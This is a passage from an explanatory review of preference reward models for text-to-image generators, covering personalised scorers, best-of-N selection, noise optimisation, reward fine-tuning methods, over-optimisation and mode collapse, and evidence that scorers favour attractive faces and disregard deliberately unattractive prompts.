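In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) think Pick-a-Pic is a poor test of this because it was not designed to bring out differences between users. For their own dataset, PIGBench, they asked 75 people to rank four images for each of 5 to 15 prompts. They left out groups of images that seemed unlikely to divide opinion, so people probably disagree more in PIGBench than they would in ordinary use.

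PIGReward starts from a few of a person's past choices. A vision-language model generates an explanation for each choice, and a second model uses these explanations to infer which criteria matter to that person and to score new images on them. The explanations are guesses, since nobody asked the users for their reasons. *PreferThinker* (2025) similarly predicts a profile of a person's likes and dislikes before evaluating new images for them.

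PIGReward predicted 84.9% of the choices in PIGBench. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same past choices, predicted 64.2%, and PickScore, which gets no information about the user, predicted 51.9%. The advantage is large, but the test was probably small. Nearly all the reported percentages are whole multiples of 1/106, which suggests it had about a hundred pairs or fewer.

On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward reached 63.8% accuracy, only about two points more than the model it was built from, which reached 61.5% with the same past choices and no extra training. The results for general scorers look unreliable. HPS v2 supposedly got 6.65% when ties were left out, though guessing should get about 50%, and PickScore got 54.3%, far below the accuracy that Kirstain and colleagues found.

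A simpler option is to keep the existing scorers and learn how much each one matters to a user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) gives each user a set of weights $\lambda_u$ and calculates

$$R_u(x,y)=\sum_i \lambda_{u,i}\,r_i(x,y)$$

where each $r_i$ is the score from one scorer. This predicted around 90% of the choices of simulated users. But those users' choices came from a weighted sum of the same scores, so the method only had to recover the weights. Real people may care about things that none of the scorers measure.

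*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents PAMELA, a much larger dataset than PIGBench. It has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, with about 15 people rating each image. The researchers removed harmful images and asked only about aesthetic quality, so the disagreements are about taste.

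Their model learns a vector for each user in the training data. For a new user, it takes 15 images the person has rated, finds the five training users with the most similar taste, and blends their vectors. *Premier* (2026), which uses such vectors to steer the generator, also represents new users as combinations of known ones. Someone whose taste resembles nobody's in the training data may not benefit much from either method.

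Maerten and colleagues' model correctly predicted 66.3% of the time which of two images a new user had rated higher. The figure was 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user, and 51.1% for LAION's aesthetic predictor. The two-point gain from knowing something about the user is small, but many pairs had nearly equal ratings, and the model's accuracy rose to almost 80% when the researchers left out the closest ones.

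The difference between a single score and the personalised model is clearer when people disagree. If one user prefers A and another prefers B, a single score can match only one of them, so its accuracy is 50%. The personalised model got 61.4% for users it had seen in training and 55.2% for new users. It can therefore recover some of what averaging loses, but for new users it is not much better than chance.

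Maerten and colleagues also tested whether personal scores lead to better pictures. They used their model to improve prompts for six users, then asked people to compare the resulting pictures. Pictures made for the person judging them had an Elo rating of 1065, pictures made for someone else had 1038, and pictures from the original prompts had 1016. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose a picture made for them over one made for another user about 54% of the time.

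Pictures from prompts optimized with HPSv3 had a rating of 959, lower than the originals. Even pictures made for somebody else were much more popular than the HPSv3 pictures, so most of the advantage over HPSv3 had little to do with matching pictures to individual people.

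## How do these preferences change a diffusion model?

Developers can use recorded preferences to search a generator's outputs for images that score well, which leaves its weights unchanged. They can also tune the weights so that the generator produces such images directly. Both methods can turn a slight tendency in people's choices into an obvious feature of the images, and tuning can exaggerate the tendency much more.

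### Picking the best of many images

The simplest method is best-of-N selection. The developer generates N images for a prompt from different starting noises, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the test where people preferred PickScore's selection 71.4% of the time, Kirstain and colleagues used a version of this method that also varied the wording of the prompt.

Xu and colleagues used ImageReward, PickScore and HPS to select images from pools of 64 per prompt, then compared the selections with ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators preferred ImageReward's selections 73.3% of the time, PickScore's 72.2% and HPS's 67.2%.

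Ordinary images had an average ImageReward score of 0.11, compared with 0.70 for images selected with PickScore and 1.34 for those selected with ImageReward. Selecting with ImageReward raised the score about twice as much as selecting with PickScore, but annotators preferred ImageReward's selections only about one percentage point more often than PickScore's. Much of the extra score seems not to reflect any improvement that people could see.

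### How a weak trait becomes a strong one

Suppose that images with more saturated colours tend to score slightly higher. Let $s$ be an image's score and $t$ its colour saturation, both measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. If both are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, then

$$t = \rho\,s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$$

where $z$ is the part of the saturation that has nothing to do with the score. Selecting the highest score does nothing to $z$, which still averages zero. The average saturation of the selected image is therefore

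$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(s_1,\dots,s_N)]$$

The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, saturation rises by $0.3 \times 2.34 \approx 0.70$ standard deviations.

| Images to choose from | Average score of the best | Rise in a trait with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 |
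| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between saturation and score, about 77% of the images chosen by best-of-64 selection are more saturated than the old average. Images more than two standard deviations above that average go from 2.3% of the total to about 9%. A correlation of this size is easy to overlook because it accounts for only 9% of the variation in the score, and when two images are compared, the higher-scoring one is more saturated only about 60% of the time.

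The trait could also be a pretty face or lighter skin, and raters don't need to have cared about it. If they preferred sharp images, and sharp images happened to be more saturated, selection would still increase saturation.

The calculation depends on the correlation among images *for the same prompt*, because best-of-N selection compares only those images. If landscapes score higher than portraits, selection still won't produce more landscapes. If a generator gives nearly the same colours every time, a change of 0.70 standard deviations may be too small to notice.

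The 64-image pools show the effect with a real trait, the ImageReward score. Selecting with ImageReward raised this score by 1.23, and selecting with PickScore raised it by 0.60, or 49% as much. Under the same assumptions, this implies a correlation of about 0.49 between the two scorers. Even this moderate correlation was enough for selecting with PickScore to raise the ImageReward score substantially.

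Unlike best-of-N selection, tuning is not limited by the number of images in a pool. With the penalty described in the previous section, the tuned generator's probabilities become proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is now the raw score. If the original scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tuning shifts the average score by $\sigma/\beta$ standard deviations and the trait by $\rho\sigma/\beta$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the score rises by five standard deviations and the trait by 1.5. Best-of-N selection would need roughly two million images per prompt to produce the same shift.

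### Adjusting the starting noise

Instead of trying 64 random noises, a developer can start with one and improve it. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, calculate how a small change to each number in the noise would affect the score of the finished image, then change the noise in the direction that raises it. They repeat this 50 times and keep the best image. In the notation used earlier, where $M(x_T,p)$ is the image that the generator makes from noise $x_T$ and prompt $p$, each update is

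$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + \eta\,\nabla_{x_T}\Big[K(x_T) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i\big(M(x_T,p),\,p\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, each $r_i$ is a scorer and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. The term $K$ keeps the noise looking like noise:

$$K(x_T) = (d-1)\log\lVert x_T\rVert - \tfrac12\lVert x_T\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is how many numbers the noise contains. This is largest when the noise has length $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is very close to the length of almost all random noise of that size. Without this term, the updates could lead to noise unlike anything the generator received in training, and the resulting image might be nonsense.

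The method needs the gradient of the score with respect to the noise, and gradients through dozens of denoising steps tend to explode or vanish. ReNO avoids this by using generators trained to produce an image in a single step. ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, while earlier methods for many-step generators took at least ten minutes.

ReNO keeps the generator fixed and changes only the scorer, so it gives a rare direct view of how each scorer changes the images. Eyring and colleagues ran it on the one-step generator SD-Turbo with each scorer separately. They measured how well the images matched the colours in prompts such as "A yellow reindeer and a blue elephant", and how highly LAION's aesthetic predictor rated the images.

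| Scorer used to adjust the noise | Colour match | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIP | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| HPS v2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

ImageReward improved prompt fidelity the most but made images look slightly worse, while PickScore and HPS v2 improved looks and helped less with fidelity. This is surprising, because ImageReward's annotators had instructions to put image quality before prompt fidelity in most cases. The design of the scorer may matter more than the instructions. ImageReward's BLIP base, unlike CLIP, compares text and image in detail, which should help it detect details such as whether an elephant is yellow and a reindeer blue.

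When ReNO used all four scorers, people preferred its images to SD-Turbo's ordinary ones 77% of the time, and to those of the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) more than 60% of the time. But four generators of different sizes and designs ended up with similar benchmark results after ReNO. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the scorers, which are not good at judging complex scenes, were limiting further improvement.

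### Sending the score back through the denoising steps

ReNO has to repeat its search for every image. A developer can instead use the gradient of the score to change the generator's weights, so that users get higher-scoring images without extra computation for each one.

Xu and colleagues developed a method of this kind, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), after looking at ImageReward scores during generation. At each of 40 denoising steps, they predicted the finished image and scored the prediction. For the first 15 steps all the scores were low, and only after about step 30 could they reliably tell good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore uses the last ten steps:

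1. It takes a prompt and some random noise, and denoises as usual up to a randomly chosen step near the end.
2. It predicts the finished image directly from that point.
3. It scores the prediction and adjusts the weights to raise the score.

Only the chosen step contributes to the gradient. Between these updates, the generator is also trained on its original task of predicting noise in captioned pictures, which keeps it from changing too much. Xu and colleagues took these pictures from a set of 625,000 with high aesthetic scores, so even the training meant to preserve the original model favours a particular taste.

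After ReFL with ImageReward, people preferred the tuned model's images 58.4% of the time over those of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures were 56.9% with PickScore and 52.9% with HPS. These rates are much lower than the 73.3% for best-of-64 selection, but the tuned model generates only one image instead of 64.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, a method that scores the finished image instead of a prediction of it. DRaFT can in principle trace the score back through every denoising step. Doing so naively takes about a terabyte of memory for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. DRaFT saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, and by training LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen network. A variant, DRaFT-K, traces the score back through only the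 last K steps.

AlignProp, a similar method, also treats the whole generation process as one differentiable calculation. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), it can tune a generator to reliably produce exactly two of an object if the score is higher for images with two. All these methods need a score with a gradient, which a person's click doesn't have, so they depend on a reward model in place of the person.

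Researchers disagree about how many steps to trace back. Xu and colleagues found that always using the last step made training unstable and gave bad results, which is why ReFL picks the step at random. Clark and colleagues found that using the last step alone gave the best results for the computing time, and that aesthetic scores fell when they went beyond about ten steps because the gradients exploded. *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tracing back only a few steps can ruin a generator until it produces pure noise, and that fewer steps do more damage.

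All three teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the choice of generator can't explain the difference. Clark and colleagues' LoRA weights may have made training more stable, since they leave the original network untouched. Ren and colleagues have a good theoretical objection to stopping early, because the gradient then leaves out how the earlier steps affect the image. But tuning on the last step affects every step, since they all use the same weights. Clark and colleagues had to use the tuned weights for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially.

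### Treating denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the scorer. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a decision about which slightly cleaner image comes next, given the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number. The scorer rates only the finished image.

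*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the gradient of the average score, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r(x_0,p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,p)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,p)$ is the probability of moving from one noisy image to the next. The gradient term points towards weights that would make that move more likely, and the score $r$ determines how strongly to push. If an image of a castle scores well, training makes every step that led to it more likely.

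The scorer can be anything that returns a number, including a person. But learning is slow, because a single number covers dozens of steps and doesn't show which of them helped. DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. Clark and colleagues, who obtained that figure from DDPO's developers, report that DRaFT maximises the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, adapt a newer algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to image generators. GRPO generates several images for each prompt and replaces each raw score with

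$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Images that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. This suits preference scores well, since they are meaningful only in comparison with other images for the same prompt.

Many recent generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the starting noise usually determines the whole path to the image. Reinforcement learning needs randomness at each step so that it can compare different decisions. Flow-GRPO adds this randomness and adjusts each step so that, in theory, the distribution of images stays the same.

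Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, training pushes as hard on a trivial difference as on a large one. Suppose four images score 21.00, 21.01, 21.02 and 21.03, so PickScore would predict an almost even split between any two. GRPO converts these scores to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 18, 19, 20 and 21 would give the same numbers, although PickScore would then predict a strong preference for the last image over the first. When most images in a group are equally good, training could favour the ones with saturated colour just because PickScore rates them slightly higher.

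### Training on the choices directly

Diffusion-DPO can train on Pick-a-Pic's pairs without a reward model because the penalty formula also works in reverse. Rearranged, it gives the score that would lead to any particular tuned generator:

$$s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two images for the same prompt. Substituting this score into the usual pairwise loss for a reward model gives a loss for the generator.

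A diffusion model can't easily calculate the probability of a particular image, so Diffusion-DPO uses its denoising error instead. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded image $y$ and measures how well the generator predicts that noise:

$$e_\theta(y) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t,x,t)\rVert^2$$

where $y_t$ is the image with the noise added. A low error roughly means that the generator is likely to produce images like $y$. Writing $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the error of the original generator, the loss is

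$$L = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(-\kappa\big\{[e_\theta(y_w)-e_{\text{ref}}(y_w)] - [e_\theta(y_l)-e_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]\big\}\Big)$$

The first square bracket is negative when the tuned generator is better than the original at denoising the chosen image $y_w$. The second is positive when it is worse than the original at denoising the rejected image $y_l$. Both changes reduce the loss. The constant $\kappa$ includes $\beta$. When $\kappa$ is larger, a smaller change reduces the loss by the same amount, so the generator stays closer to the original.

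The loss depends only on the difference between the brackets, so it can fall even when the tuned generator gets worse at denoising both images. Suppose the original generator has an error of 0.10 on both images, and the tuned one has an error of 0.12 on the chosen image and 0.20 on the rejected one. The expression in braces is then $0.02-0.10=-0.08$, and with $\kappa=50$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02.

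*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that this happens in practice. As training continues, the error on chosen images can keep growing while the gap between chosen and rejected images widens, and the pictures become oversaturated or distorted. The paper adds a safeguard to prevent this. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, a version of SDXL tuned with the safeguard averaged 0.88 on ImageReward, compared with 0.74 for the original, while the aesthetic score hardly changed (5.98 against 6.00). Zhang and colleagues' test of ordinary Diffusion-DPO on SDXL gave a similar ImageReward score, 0.87.

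These gains are modest, and they were measured by scoring models rather than people. A scoring model trained on similar choices may share the tuned generator's faults, so its scores are a poor test of whether tuning went too far. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) compares Diffusion-DPO and related methods by how often their images beat SDXL's, because win rates are more robust than average scores. It proposes using what the model learned through DPO as guidance during generation, to keep more of the original model's fidelity.

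Training a generator directly on the pairs also makes the contents of the dataset more important. Abdel Magid and colleagues found abusive images among the preferred ones in Pick-a-Pic. Those images had helped to train PickScore, which outputs a score, but in Diffusion-DPO the generator learns to reproduce the preferred images. Even a small number of abusive images could therefore matter, though how much depends on how many survived filtering.

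General preference tests don't measure whether tuning makes unsafe images more or less common. Xu and colleagues, for example, based their win rates on people's overall rankings of images from ReFL and the original generator. To measure the change, researchers would need to run the same prompts through a generator before and after tuning and count the unsafe images. Harmless prompts would be especially useful for checking whether tuning had made the generator add sexual content that nobody asked for.

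### When a higher score means a worse picture

The formula for a trait also explains why raising a score too far can backfire. An image's appeal to people is only one of the things that affect its score. Suppose appeal has a correlation of 0.5 with the score. Everything else in the score, such as a bias toward fine texture, then has a combined correlation of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\approx0.87$. Best-of-64 selection raises appeal by 1.17 standard deviations and everything else by 2.03.

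Slightly more texture may do no harm at first, because most people won't mind it. But a reward model is trained on ordinary images, and strong optimisation produces images outside its training data. The score can then keep rising while the pictures get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Xu and colleagues trained an image generator with a method called RAFT. In each round, they generated ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, kept the one with the highest ImageReward score for each prompt, and trained the generator on those images. People preferred the resulting images to the original generator's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

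Each round selected images for a higher score, and people liked the results less each time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But repeatedly training a generator on its own output could also have damaged it, and they did not run a version with randomly selected images to separate the two effects. The same comparison included the method that Wu and colleagues used with the first HPS, which trains once on high-scoring images and labels low-scoring ones "Weird image." Its win rate was 55.2%, compared with 58.8% for ReFL.

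Clark and colleagues observed over-optimisation with several scores. When they tuned Stable Diffusion to raise its CLIP similarity, the similarity rose but image quality fell after many steps. They also tuned it to make images that were hard to compress, which favours busy detail, and the model produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

Preference scores caused subtler problems. HPS v2 made pictures more colourful but less photorealistic. A generator tuned on a mixture of PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor added elaborate detail even when the prompt called for something simple. But it almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original generator did so less than half the time.

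A style can also spread beyond the prompts used in tuning. Clark and colleagues tuned one generator with HPS v2 on only 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, and the generator then applied the same style to other subjects. Raters' preferences about one kind of picture may therefore affect pictures of things they never judged.

### Losing variety

None of the scores described here rewards variety. Each rates a single image, so a generator that repeats one excellent picture gets a higher average than one that produces many good pictures. In the previous section's two-image example, maximising the score eliminated the image that 30% of people preferred.

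Clark and colleagues observed the same collapse in real generators. When they tuned on the aesthetic score, the images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced very similar pictures whatever the starting noise. They tried to prevent this by randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training, so that the generator couldn't exploit any particular weakness, but the generator still collapsed. They then added a reward for differences between images, which restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic scores and made some pictures overly stylised.

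The problem also occurs when a model is tuned without gradients from the scorer. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses the equivalent problem in generators tuned with methods such as DDPO.

ReNO, by contrast, made images more varied. Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 starting noises for each of about a hundred prompts and measured how similar the images for each prompt were. For SD-Turbo, the average similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.71 after ReNO. The many-step model from which SD-Turbo derives had a similarity of 0.62, so ReNO recovered some of the variety that SD-Turbo had lost when its developers made it faster. ReNO can settle on a different good image for each starting noise because it searches from each one separately and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas tuning changes one set of weights that every image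 must share.

This difference matters for people who download a generator, because they may not have a choice about tuning. For example, developers used reward tuning to make HyperSDXL, a publicly available one-step version of SDXL. People preferred its images to SDXL's even without ReNO, but its users get the reward model's preferences along with the extra speed.

When the tuning is stored in separate LoRA weights, multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 adjusts its strength, giving images between those of the original generator and the fully tuned one. Clark and colleagues tested this by tuning a generator on HPS v2 and checking its images with PickScore. Scaling down the LoRA weights preserved the improvement better than stopping the training early or adding a penalty for moving away from the original model.

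## Do the scores reward attractive faces and conventional beauty?

Selection and tuning can magnify a slight tendency in people's choices. One of the best documented of these tendencies is a preference for attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues traced this preference from the people who rank images, through the reward models, to the faces that generators produce.

### Ranking photographs as if they were generated

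Ordinary preference data can't show whether raters favour attractive faces, because a better generator may draw faces that are both more attractive and less flawed. Mannering and colleagues got around this by mixing real photographs with generated faces and presenting them all as AI-generated. They recruited 51 people online and kept the 47 who completed the survey and did not withdraw consent. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a generator.

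Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. For each set, the researchers calculated how much more attractive the participant had found the higher-ranked of the two real photographs. Neither photograph contained image-generation errors, so these differences should average about zero if people ranked on image quality alone.

Some participants ranked faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for quality, p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). They also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

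The link was stronger under the aesthetic wording when the two groups were compared directly (p = 0.028). This is modest evidence that wording matters, since only 47 people were divided between the two instructions. People who took longer over the survey also showed less bias, but that could easily be chance.

A bigger problem is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have called it attractive to be consistent. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this. Having one group rank the faces and another rate their attractiveness would remove the problem.

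### A simulated leaderboard

Developers often cite leaderboards such as LMArena's, where visitors compare images from two generators and their choices determine each generator's Elo rating. To see how attractiveness might affect such a ranking, Mannering and colleagues set up a contest between real and generated faces. They took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set of four, then replayed the participants' choices in 10,000 random orders.

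The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead of the real photographs, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale. When the researchers reversed the selection, the photographs led by only 12 points, a win rate of about 52%.

The generated faces averaged 33.8 points higher in attractiveness in the first contest, while the photographs averaged only 9.8 points higher in the second. The smaller lead in the second contest is therefore what we would expect if attractiveness mattered a lot.

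The generated faces scored higher than the photographs under both wordings, by 117 points when the question was about quality and 131 when it was about aesthetics. Those leads correspond to win rates of about 66% and 68%.

The simulation shows that a leaderboard could reward attractive faces, but it doesn't measure how much any existing leaderboard does. The researchers deliberately chose uneven match-ups, and real leaderboards include many pictures without faces. The standard error of 0.6 points reflects only variation from the random order of the matches, so a different group of 47 people could have produced a much larger or smaller gap.

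### Changing one facial feature at a time

Mannering and colleagues next tested whether reward models had learned the same tendency. They used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time in 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a dataset with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "Young", "Wearing Hat" and "Attractive". For each photograph, they made four edits per attribute, of random strength and in either direction, producing 16,000 images.

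They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the score followed the strength of the edit.

| Reward model | Correlation with "Attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

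"Attractive" had the strongest correlation with the scores of every preference model except ImageReward, where it ranked fourth. It was not among the top five for CLIP or LAION's aesthetic predictor, which served as controls. PickScore, HPS v2.1 and MPS are fine-tuned from CLIP, so their higher scores for attractive faces probably came from raters' choices rather than from CLIP's web data.

The caption could also have influenced the result, because a scorer that receives only "a photo of a face" has little to score except looks. The researchers therefore tried an empty caption, a caption based on the edited attribute, and a description of each image written by a language model. The descriptions usually weakened the correlation. They eliminated it for ImageReward, but the other four models still favoured attractive faces.

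An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also smooth the skin or sharpen the picture, which can make the results misleading. When *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* tested changes in skin lightness, the effects it found on generated faces often shrank or reversed on real photographs.

For this reason, Mannering and colleagues also tested unedited photographs. They focused on HPSv3 because most of the other models had learned only from generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of faces that people had rated for beauty. Attractiveness would then account for about 12% of the variation in scores.

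They also used LASSO regression, which drops weak predictors as its penalty on complexity increases. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while every other attribute had dropped out by 0.25. This rules out editing faults as the whole explanation. But attractive celebrities may also appear in better-lit and better-composed photographs, and HPSv3 could be rewarding the lighting and composition instead.

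In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs and disagreed about "Attractive" on 377 of them, compared with only three for eyeglasses. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classifies "Attractive" as a subjective label that depends entirely on the observer.

Random disagreement usually weakens a correlation, so it probably didn't create this one. But the labels could reflect a consistent taste that other people don't share, in which case the result would apply only to that kind of beauty. The ranking study avoids this problem because it used each participant's own ratings.

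### Why ImageReward differs

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward favours attractive faces less strongly because its instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Rating the images before ranking them may also have made its annotators look more carefully.

The effect of wording in the ranking study supports this explanation, but ImageReward also starts from BLIP instead of CLIP. BLIP compares text and image more closely, which could explain why a full description eliminated the bias.

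HPSv3 doesn't use CLIP but still scores attractive faces higher, which is some evidence that CLIP is not the whole explanation. However, its training data included Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, so this bias could come from either the data or the model.

Ma and colleagues trained three models from the same starting model, each on a separate dataset. Scoring the edited faces with all three would show how much the training data affect the scores. It wouldn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the raters and images also differ between datasets.

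### Asking for an unattractive face

A scorer's bias toward attractive faces could be harmless if the prompt overrode it. Mannering and colleagues tested this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using ReNO to adjust the starting noise and HPS v2.1 as the scorer. They trained a separate model to rate attractiveness from 0 to 1, then used it to rate 5,000 images from each generator before and after the adjustment.

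PixArt-α's faces initially matched the prompt, but optimising for the HPS v2.1 score made them match it less and raised their average attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though HPS v2.1 had received the same prompt. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

HPS v2.1 may have trouble with the word "unattractive", since a model could respond to "attractive" and largely miss the prefix. But the scorer also made faces more attractive when the prompt was just "a photo of a face". Predicted attractiveness also rose when the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2.1, and when they tuned a generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. Faces also became younger and more often female.

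These results rely on an automated measure of beauty trained on labels from CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500. It matched 81% of the CelebA labels held back for testing, but that doesn't show it would agree with people about generated faces. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) found that three other automated measures correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61. Those measures suggested that faces from successive versions of Midjourney were becoming less attractive relative to photographs, while human ratings suggested they were becoming more attractive.

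The general tendency also appears with human judges. Alvero and colleagues asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of generated and photographed faces on a seven-point scale. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on average, although the prompts never mentioned looks. Preference tuning may be one reason, but training data, filtering and design also vary between generators, and the study could not separate their effects.

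### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction takes the original score $S$ and the predicted attractiveness $A$, and calculates

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

Suppose $\beta_0$ is −2, and one face scores 10.5 with an attractiveness of 0.9 while another scores 9.5 with an attractiveness of 0.2. The first score drops by 1.8 to 8.7 and the second by 0.4 to 9.1, so the second face now ranks higher. The constant $\beta_1$ shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't change their order.

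The researchers choose the two constants by minimising

$$L = \lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2 + \lambda\,I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term penalises changes to the scores. The second contains the mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness reduces uncertainty about its corrected score, and is zero when the two are independent. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of the dependence but changes the scores more.

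The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested it on another 9,000. The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores fell from 0.33 to 0.09. It didn't reach zero partly because the loss also penalises changing the scores. If scores and attractiveness were normally distributed, the best correction under their setting for $\lambda$ would leave a correlation of about 0.06.

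The difference matters most when a developer selects from many images. If these correlations hold among images for the same prompt, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 would raise attractiveness by about 0.77 standard deviations before the correction and 0.21 after it.

The researchers also tested PickScore, HPS v2.1 and MPS, as well as images from four more generators. The uncorrected correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, and none was above 0.11 after correction. Even the uncorrected correlations are well below those for edited faces, probably because ordinary images differ in many ways besides attractiveness.

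The correction requires few resources, but it depends on the automated judge. If the judge misses a feature that people find attractive, a generator tuned on the corrected score can still exploit that feature. If attractive faces in the sample also happen to be sharper, the correction may penalise sharpness. It also does not help with Diffusion-DPO, which uses no score.

### Pictures that are meant to be ugly or sad

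*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) raises the broader objection that tuning generators towards average taste makes them disregard deliberate requests for unattractive images. An artist might want a blurred photograph, clashing colours or a frightened face, and a scorer that rewards conventional beauty would score these as failures.

The experiment began with 300 captions of everyday photographs. A language model rewrote each one to include two to four qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or a lack of detail. Each image generator made one image from the original caption and another from the rewritten one. A vision-language model judged which image fitted the rewritten caption better, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human evaluators.

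Guo and colleagues then gave the rewritten prompt to several scorers and checked whether they preferred the same image.

| Scorer | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Other statistics from Guo and colleagues imply that the deliberately unattractive image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. The high figures are therefore not very impressive, since a scorer that always chose that image would do about as well as CLIP. The low figures are more informative because HPSv3 must have chosen the conventional image in most pairs, even though the prompt asked for the opposite.

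PickScore and the first HPS usually chose the image the prompt described, so a preference for beauty doesn't always override the prompt. HPSv3 may have done poorly because it was trained on near-unanimous choices. Guo and colleagues argue that this removed the disagreements where unusual tastes would appear.

They also tested emotion, using an image editor to make happy faces sad, angry or fearful while trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 chose the angry image only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for HPS v2 and 96% for BLIP. For sadness, the figures were 44%, 88% and 95%.

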